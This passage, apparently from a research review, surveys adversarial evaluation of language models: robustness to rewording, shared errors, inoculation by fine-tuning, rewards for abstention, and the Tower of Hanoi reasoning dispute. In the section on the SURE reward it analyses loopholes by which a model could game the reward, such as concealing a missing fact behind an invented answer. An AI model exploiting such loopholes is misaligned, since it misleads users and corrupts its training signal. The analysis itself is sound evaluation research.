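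Part of this link is unavoidable, since a model that is always right always gives the same answer. The researchers therefore compared their results with a chance baseline. If a model gets each version right with probability *p*, independently, it gets all 24 right with probability *p*²⁴, which is 48% for an accuracy of 97% and 0.5% for an accuracy of 80%. The models were far more robust than this, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that all items are equally hard. A model that always solves 80 easy items and never solves the other 20 also has 80% accuracy, but it is robust on at least 80% of the items.

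The pattern also has exceptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. In FinQA, one of the table-reading tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of 14 models, 4%, but the highest robustness, 63%, because a model that nearly always fails is also consistent.

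The biggest limitation is that the study used only edits that kept the meaning and were not selected to mislead a model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to adversarial edits or edits that change the meaning. They also tested no closed models.

Results from two other tests are consistent with the claim that mastery brings robustness. When *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* added only clauses that a model had classified as irrelevant, models lost almost no accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points on maths problems with distractors, but its best model, Qwen3-8B, was only 71.4% accurate overall, so these models had not mastered the task.

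Misleading text is harder to reconcile with the argument. In *Lost in the Noise*, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue by 50 points, although some of the text may have contradicted the correct answer. Edits that make a problem unanswerable are the clearest counterexample. On UMWP, three commercial models solved nearly all the answerable problems but often failed to abstain on the unanswerable ones, which required the separate skill of noticing that a problem has no solution.

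High accuracy is therefore a reasonable sign that a model will handle harmless rewording, but a poor predictor of how it will respond when an edit changes the correct answer or introduces a plausible wrong one.

### When models give the same wrong answer

Another way to look for shared weaknesses is to check which wrong answers models choose. Two models may both fail a hard item, but if they are only guessing, they will often pick different wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

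Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after allowing for those similarities. Common training data could produce this pattern, because the models would have learned the same misconceptions. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be correct answers to mislabelled questions, and the models will agree on those answers.

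Shared errors limit how much an auditor gains by consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared failures only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used probes of internal activations to see which claims 15 open models treated as true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

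### Which failures are shared

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them. Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, then analyzed the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) had failed. To test whether the groups apply to other models, Saban left out one model at a time and predicted which groups it would mostly fail.

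Predicting a model's failures from a majority vote of the other models gave an AUC of 0.74, and predicting them from the results of the most similar model gave 0.88. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a group the model mostly fails above one it mostly passes, so guessing would score 0.5. Some failures are therefore common to most of the models, and others only to similar ones. These figures are uncertain because 55% of the individual results were missing and Saban filled the gaps with averages.

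All four models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, but this count may overstate how many failures they share. Of the 836 tasks, 809 come from two benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP (a set of short programming tasks). At least one of the four models failed 91% of the MMLU tasks and 98% of the MBPP tasks, which is implausibly high. On one group of business questions, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. A grading or formatting fault is a more likely explanation for these results than a lack of knowledge, and it would make the four models look alike.

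Results on the other four benchmarks suggest the opposite. Of the 307 failed tasks, 280 (91%) were failed by only some of the four models. Chance errors probably account for some of these, but failures on ordinary tasks seem to be less widely shared than the overall count suggests.

Saban also tested five models on 363 conversation tasks. All five failed one group of 162, mostly the longest conversations. Only GPT-5.4 failed another group of 21, which Saban suspects was due to a fault in the test software. Apparent differences between models, like apparent similarities, can come from the test.

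The best evidence for shared failures concerns misleading word overlap and missing information. Sentences that resembled the question fooled all four models that Jia and Liang studied closely, and three related fact checkers overlooked many of the same gaps. Failures to abstain on UMWP appeared in models from three developers. The Tülu results suggested that training goals may be partly responsible.

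Failures that depend on the exact text of an attack seem more specific to one model, as with the gibberish of 2017 and the extra drop in score for models used to select the test items. The tendency to go along with nonsense also seems more model-specific, since BullshitBench scores varied widely between developers, probably because of their training choices.

The causes of shared failures remain uncertain because models that share training data often also share a design and a training goal. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train copies of the same network on different data, or with different rewards, and check which failures the copies still share.

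## Retraining on the failures and testing on other tasks

Retraining a model on a small number of the items it failed can help explain the failure. If a hundred examples fix it, the original training data probably lacked items of that kind. If retraining makes no difference, the limitation may be in the model itself. A model that improves after retraining also needs to be tested on other tasks that require the same skill, because it may have learned only to pass the one test set.

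### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure. An auditor splits the adversarial test set into a small training part and a test part, then scores the model on the original test and the adversarial test part. The auditor then trains the model further on the adversarial training part until its score on ordinary development questions stops improving, and scores it on both tests again. There are three main outcomes.

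| Adversarial score after retraining | Original score after retraining | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the level of the original score | Stays the same | Gap in the original training data |
| Barely changes | Stays the same | Limit of the model |
| Rises or stays the same | Falls | Peculiarity of the adversarial set |

Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes in tests of inference, which use pairs of sentences like those in SNLI. For the negation test, a program added "and false is not true" to the second sentence. This doesn't change the meaning, but it introduces the word "not", which models associated with contradiction. After retraining on 100 such examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training data, a network called ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost, and its score on the original test stayed high.

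Retraining on misspellings such as "ordets" for "orders" produced the second outcome. It did little to improve either of the two networks tested, or a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter.

A test of numerical reasoning produced the third outcome. In one item, the model must decide whether "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" implies that he has less than 750 pounds. After retraining on 100 examples, ESIM recovered all the lost accuracy but became much worse at the original task. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could get over 80% of the items right. For example, 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral".

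Jia and Liang's distractors also led to the third outcome. After retraining on 400 examples, the reading model BiDAF recovered more than 60% of the performance it had lost, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of each passage, as in Jia and Liang's own retraining.

These diagnoses are less certain than the table suggests. Every item in the negation test ends with the same phrase, so ESIM may only have learned to ignore that phrase. The result shows that the failure was easy to remove, but not that the model understands negation. The second outcome may depend on the number of examples or the training method. The procedure also needs a reasonable balance of labels. One related test contains only contradictions, so retraining on it would teach a model to answer "contradiction" every time.

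Later work ran into similar problems. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), retraining RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered items about tables raised its scores on altered items but lowered them on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the concern that retrained models overfit to quirks of the challenge set. This concern also applies to retraining on SufficientFacts and AddDoc, because the same procedure produced both the training and test items.

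### How people and models handle a missing fact

Several studies from 2026 retrained reasoning models to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first tested how people handle such questions. They recruited 126 people online and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24, half of them answerable. The maths questions came from QuestBench and the common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Participants chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing.

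People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones, especially in maths. They spent about the same time on both kinds, with an estimated difference of 3%, but the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 20%. The participants had read that some questions had no answer and had seen an example of each kind, so the study doesn't show how often people notice a gap they aren't expecting.

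The reasoning models' prompt similarly warned that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed this. Even so, models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people and wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. The ordinary versions of the same models were better at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore blame the reasoning training, as the smaller comparison in AbstentionBench had suggested.

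They also looked for where a model first mentioned the gap, using a language model to judge each sentence of the reasoning separately. The first mention came within about the first 25% of the text. The model being tested then kept going, often by trying the solution again.

The 25% figure may be too low, because it depends on the first sentence the judge flags. The judge's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across the two kinds of sentence, was 87%. If the judge wrongly flagged just 5% of ordinary sentences, each independently of the others, it would flag at least one of the first ten 40% of the time. Some of the early "mentions" may be the judge's mistakes.

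### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues then retrained four models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Their reward, called SURE, is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

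Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If the judge finds no such sentence in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is zero.

Suppose sentence 10 of a model's response identifies a gap, and the model writes 30 more sentences before abstaining. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40, or about 0.63. If it had abstained after sentence 12, the reward would have been about 0.92.

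The formula has two loopholes. First, a model can raise its reward by mentioning the gap later instead of stopping sooner. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the reasoning became shorter while the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier. Second, the formula gives wrong answers a higher reward when they conceal the gap. A model that invents a number gets 0.5 if it never mentions the gap, but about 0.13 if it mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40.

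The abstract gives the average gain in abstention as 14.7%, while the results section gives a rise in recall of 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. The reasoning became 44% shorter on average, dropping from 1,261 to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones.

Simpler rewards produced more abstention but fewer correct answers. The table shows results on AbstentionBench for the 4-billion-parameter models. "Length penalty" means a reward for correctness minus a penalty for long replies.

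| Reward used in retraining | Abstained: subjective or false premise | Abstained: other unanswerable | Correct: answerable, subjective or false-premise sets | Correct: other answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |

SURE's advantage is thus that it raised abstention without lowering accuracy on these questions.

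The gain is weak evidence that the retrained models would also do better on other tasks. No test question appeared in the training data, but the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so a model could learn to recognise QuestBench's one kind of edit, a single missing value. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested the retrained models on HotpotQA and other benchmarks, but only to check that they could still answer ordinary questions. The same language model judged abstention in both training and testing, so the retrained models may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

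### Three other ways to train abstention

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained models to judge whether a problem can be answered before trying to solve it. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model lists what it knows and what it needs, then writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The reward depends on whether the model follows this format, acts on its verdict and gives the right response, with a small adjustment for length.

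Asking for missing information can be more useful than abstaining. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for an answer written as a formula with the missing value left as a variable, and 0.3 for plain abstention. Answering on a stated assumption received −0.3, and silently inventing a value received −1.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models on ordinary maths problems, with no unanswerable questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate amount *c* for replying "I don't know". A model that has probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of *p* by answering, so abstaining is better when *p* is below *c*.

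Standard reinforcement learning with this reward often produced a model that always abstained. Once nearly all replies are abstentions, correct answers are too rare to have much influence on training. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log P(correct) + *c* × log P(not wrong)

The first logarithm drops steeply as correct answers become rare, which pushes the model to keep trying. If its attempts at a problem succeed with probability *s*, the formula is highest when the model always tries if *s* is at least *c*, and tries a share (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*) of the time if *s* is lower. With *c* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.1, the model would still try 22% of the time, so this training makes guesses rarer but does not eliminate them.

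The table compares what each study used for training and for testing abstention.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | AbstentionBench and QuestBench | Other questions from the same two benchmarks |
| Gu and colleagues | Mainly maths problems with a missing premise | The same dataset, plus history, maths, science and medical questions from AbstentionBench |
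| Tong and colleagues | Competition maths problems, about 30% of them edited to lack a premise | Their own edited maths, logic and word problems, plus the maths sets UMWP and SUM |
| Arora and colleagues | Ordinary maths problems | Competition maths and all 20 AbstentionBench datasets |

### Whether the repairs carried over

Gu and colleagues report the largest gains. After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.5% of unanswerable questions, up from 18.6%, and Qwen3-30B abstained on 72.4%, up from 21.1%. But these figures pool maths problems that resemble the training data with history, science and medical questions, so they don't isolate the gain in new subjects.

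Training also made both models much more likely to abstain when they detected a gap, raising the rate from about 40% to more than 99%. The format makes this nearly automatic, however, because it requires the model to stop after the verdict "UNANSWERABLE". Training did not improve Qwen3-30B's ability to detect gaps beyond what a prompt could do. The model detected 72.9% of them after training, compared with 72.8% when the untrained version was prompted to check for missing information.

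Tong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a repair can fail to transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B on unanswerable problems from three sources, using the same amount of data each time, and tested it on their own benchmark. Its 274 problems contain several kinds of flaw, such as a missing number, a vague relationship or a definition that doesn't cover the case in question. A model scores 0 if it always invents a value and 100 if it always asks for the missing fact.

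| Unanswerable training problems | Score on the new benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| TreeCut-style deletions | 15.4 |
| Problems derived from SUM | 47.4 |
| Tong and colleagues' own edits | 51.7 |

The last row has an advantage because the same procedure produced both its training data and the benchmark. SUM did nearly as well without that advantage, so coming from a different source doesn't explain TreeCut's low score. The model trained on TreeCut may have learned only to spot breaks in its chains of prices.

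A model that abstained on every problem would score 50, and Tong and colleagues' three trained models scored only between 51.7 and 57.2. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When the prompt invited the reply "I don't know", the version of Qwen3-8B trained only on answerable problems abstained on 74.1% of UMWP's unanswerable problems, compared with 91.3% for the version trained with Tong and colleagues' method. Much of the abstention therefore didn't require special training.

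Arora and colleagues tested transfer most broadly, from solvable maths to every kind of question in AbstentionBench. Each prompt included an instruction that set the level of caution. As the instruction went from "Be optimistic but stay mindful of potential mistakes" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", the average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 to 0.677. An ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0.590.

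This is a modest success at best. In the sample, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would get an F1 of about 0.62 on the pooled questions. The trained model was also graded by exact match, while the other was graded by a language model. And an "I don't know" from the trained model does not show that it found missing information. It may abstain because a question seems too hard, which AbstentionBench counts as a mistake if the question has an answer.

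### The cost on answerable questions

Every method lowered performance on at least some answerable questions. For SURE, average accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. In a separate test, the retrained Qwen3-4B declined 18.4% of the questions it should have answered. On answerable GSM8K problems, the three smaller models were 92% to 95% accurate partway through training but only 72% to 76% accurate at the end. Either the later training sharply reduced accuracy or the two sets of figures come from different questions.

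Gu and colleagues report that correctness fell after training from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3-30B. The real drops may be larger, because these rates may cover only the questions the models answered. The judge set abstentions aside before assessing correctness, and one variant of the method has a correct rate of 89.0% but an answer rate of only 76.8%, which is impossible if both are shares of all questions. The trained models answered 92.4% and 94.7% of the answerable questions. If the correct rates do exclude abstentions, the models got about 80% and 88% of all answerable questions right.

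Tong and colleagues measured how the harm grows with more training on flawed problems. In a shorter run with 10,000 examples, they varied the share that lacked a premise.

| Share lacking a premise | Score on missing premises | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

AIME is an American maths competition. At 50%, the pattern resembles the third outcome of inoculation, in which the score on the new items rises and the original score falls.

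On AIME problems, Arora and colleagues' most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model had originally solved at most 20.9% of the problems, it lost about 15% or more of its correct answers. It also declined to answer at least 73% of the problems. This setting is a good choice if a wrong answer would be harmful and a person can take over, but a poor one if the user can easily check the answers.

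Rewarding caution can sometimes improve performance on the task itself. In a separate experiment with Minesweeper, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for ending a game without hitting a mine, even if it had not cleared the board. With *c* at 0.5, the model won 77.4% of its games, up from 67.4%, and lost 6.0% through errors, down from 17.0%. They suspect that safer moves left the model in positions that were easier to win.

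### A test for a real repair

Suppose developers have trained a model to abstain on maths problems from which a program deleted one condition. To find out whether they repaired more than that one behaviour, an auditor could use four groups of new items:

| What is new | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | A question about a drug dose omits the patient's weight | Ask for the weight |
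| The way information is removed | A problem says that apples cost "a fair price" instead of $2 | Say that the price is missing |
| Corrupted information | The question asserts a price that the source does not support, and the instructions say to use only the source | Reject the price |
| Nothing is missing | The dose question includes the weight and an irrelevant remark | Give the dose |

The third group tests for the weakness Madiraju found with usable false premises, and the last group shows whether a model has merely become more reluctant to answer.

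The auditor should report results for each group separately and test the model from before retraining with the same prompt, since a prompt alone produced much of the improvement in some of these studies. The grader should differ from the one that supplied the rewards. A successful repair would increase correct responses in the first three groups by more than the prompt does, with little or no loss in the fourth. If the gain appears only on maths problems with a deleted condition, the developers have taught the model to recognise that edit.

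## What a result does and does not show about reasoning

The score on an adversarial test set measures how one model answered one set of items under one set of conditions. People often use it to support much broader claims: that a model can reason because it passed or can't because it failed, or that users will see errors at the measured rate. No single score could settle whether AI reasons, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science on that question as far from settled.

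### What a failure or a pass can support

If the items and the grading are sound, a failure shows that the model does not apply the skill reliably under the test's conditions, but not that it lacks the skill. For example, GPT-4 almost always solved one version of the problem about Alice's brothers and sisters and almost never solved another, so it would be inaccurate to say simply that it can or cannot solve the problem.

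A pass shows only that this test did not find the weakness. If a model answers *n* independent items without a mistake, its true error rate on such items could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of a perfect run. For 300 items, the limit is 1%. The limit applies only to items made in the same way, so a model could pass every test built only by deletion and still calculate with a made-up price.

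### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A fluent speaker who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to tests that compare people with image classifiers. A machine may fail because it lacks some knowledge, or because a superficial constraint keeps it from showing knowledge it has.

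Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each so that it measures the same ability in both. For example, a classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels can't reply that a picture looks like static, so people should choose from the same list.

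A language model's constraints include the maximum reply length, the required format and the amount of reasoning allowed. At low reasoning effort, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon's maths score on *Humanity's First Exam* was a poor measure of its competence.

Auditors can also overestimate the people they compare models with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. An auditor might assume, for example, that people would get every item right, but the human solvers for *Humanity's First Exam* missed about 9% of its seed questions, which are supposed to be simple.

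But the distinction can become an excuse. If a model's defenders blame every failure on some constraint, no result can show that the model lacks the skill. They need to name the constraint, remove it and test the model again. Researchers have done this several times since Apple published a much-discussed paper in June 2025.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could adjust:

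- Tower of Hanoi: move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: make *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
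- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks.

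Other results seemed to point to a deeper problem. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few examples of larger river crossings. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

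Readers disagreed about how much this meant. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took it as further evidence that language models can't reason reliably beyond their training data. The software developer Simon Willison saw it as a more thorough version of familiar trick questions and thought the paper got more attention than it deserved.

### Impossible crossings and output limits

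Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Shojaee and colleagues written mostly by Claude Opus, found a plain error in their River Crossing test. With the test's three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the simulator still marked models wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version. They point out that the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

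Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens.

Lawsen acknowledged this after correcting an earlier calculation, and argued instead that models stop early to avoid very long answers, as one model had written it was doing. Stopping early can explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move in the middle of one. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023.

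For a third test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result suggests that the models know the algorithm, but the program is a textbook exercise, and writing it doesn't require tracking any disks. A model can know a procedure without being able to execute it, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

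Lawsen also mentioned a statistical explanation for the collapse, that errors compound over a long answer. They compound quickly in Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 99.8% chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% |
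| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 2% |

A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model has switched from reasoning to guessing. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the collapse, because it would put the first error at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Random word selection isn't the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, one disk earlier, when Shojaee and colleagues turned it off.

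### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. Two copies of it taking turns did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth. So the length of the reply was not the main obstacle, but compounding errors could still be, because splitting up the answer doesn't change the total number of moves.

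On River Crossing, the same researchers used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. With 100 pairs, the solution takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, over and over, so that no actor ever leaves their agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. That puzzle has a much shorter solution but leaves little room for a wrong choice, so a puzzle's size is evidently a poor measure of its difficulty.

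Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether models still fail at Tower of Hanoi when they don't have to work out the moves themselves. They gave each model a simple rule for which disk to move at each step and relabelled the disks so it couldn't repeat a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

They attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The errors add up over a long task until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, and two numbers fitted to the data: a noise rate, *r*, and the number of plausible ways to go wrong, *q*.

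accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With *r* at 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% for 50 steps to 63% for 100 and 22% for 200, even though the model uses the same method at each length.

The formula fitted well in nearly all the combinations tested, which covered eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again. The fit supports the idea that errors accumulate, but it doesn't prove that attention is their source. A version of the formula with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well.

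A model's mistakes may make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of the failures on three tests of AI agents, though deciding which steps were wrong took some judgement.

In *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), the prompt contained the best strategy, and the model made each move in a fresh conversation that gave only the current position. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were rare and spread evenly, so voting among several answers would remove most of them. On Checker Jumping, the errors clustered on a few hard steps that a model got wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those steps more likely, because the wrong answer usually wins.

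To deal with the hard steps, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out eight moves at a time whenever its single-move answers disagreed, starting from the current position and the one before it. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers per side, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17 per side, which take 323. The hard steps differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

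Two other studies from 2026 draw stronger conclusions. In the first, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, but both still failed on harder levels. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of brittle pattern matching, since they expect accuracy to decline gradually under real algorithmic reasoning. But they also say that errors compound with every step, which would produce an abrupt drop for any imperfect procedure.

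An answer also counted as a collapse if the model did not finish it within a fixed number of tokens, so output limits may again have affected the results. Kimi K2, the least reliable model overall, was one of only two to solve the easiest Sudoku, which suggests that formatting or chance affected some scores.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Yiu (2026) blames the models' design for their failures on long tasks. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools dropped below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. Training on ideal solutions added less than 3 percentage points, while on one task, using tools raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%. The small gain from training is consistent with a built-in limit, but a different kind of training might have worked better. GPT-5.2 also completed hundreds of moves without tools when the work was split into small pieces, so the number of steps a model can manage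 depends heavily on how the task is organised.

### What survives of the original claim

The main observation has held up. Reasoning models from 2025 often made mistakes when carrying out long procedures, even when they were given the procedure, and the output limit doesn't explain this. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 64,000 tokens and no tools, almost never wrote out a correct solution to Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks.

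We can learn nothing about the models from their results on impossible river crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced shorter reasoning near the point of collapse, but nobody has established why this happens. A model may stop attempting a task that seems too long.

The point at which reasoning fails varies with the model, the puzzle and how researchers divide up the work, so the evidence does not support a general limit on reasoning. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show where those models fail.

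Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, which more test results will not settle. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps that reaches the goal, so any illegal move is a failure of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli treat the same mistake as noise in a system that has understood the task.

### Claiming too much and too little

Construct validity is how well a test measures the skill it is said to measure. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no fixed dataset can measure something as broad as general language understanding, because every dataset reflects the tasks and sources its makers chose. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks had vague or disputed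 definitions of the skill they were meant to test, and only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models.

These criticisms also apply to adversarial test sets. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their four puzzles, each solved by listing moves, are a narrow sample of reasoning, but their title suggests a much wider conclusion.

Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) warns that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. One of his main examples is Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, which later papers cited as evidence about the state of the field even though newer models performed much better with the same distractors. Bowman argues that this practice damages researchers' credibility and leaves people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems.

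Both complaints are justified, and the Apple dispute illustrates them. Calling the result a failure of reasoning omits how narrow the task was. People who cite it today as a fact about "AI" don't mention which models failed or when.

### How audits age

An audit's results can go out of date even if its items were sound. Later models may have trained on the published items, a problem known as contamination, or on similar ones that developers made to correct the failure. In either case, a higher score doesn't prove that the reasoning failure has been fixed.

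Keeping the questions private helps, but testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. A private test also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions.

Models can also catch up with people. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its September 2024 page, *Simple Bench*, claimed that English speakers could score over 90%, while leading models scored less than 50%. The human baseline was later put at 83.7%. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%, compared with 41.7% for o1-preview. A year later, SimpleBench's statement that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, had been crossed out.

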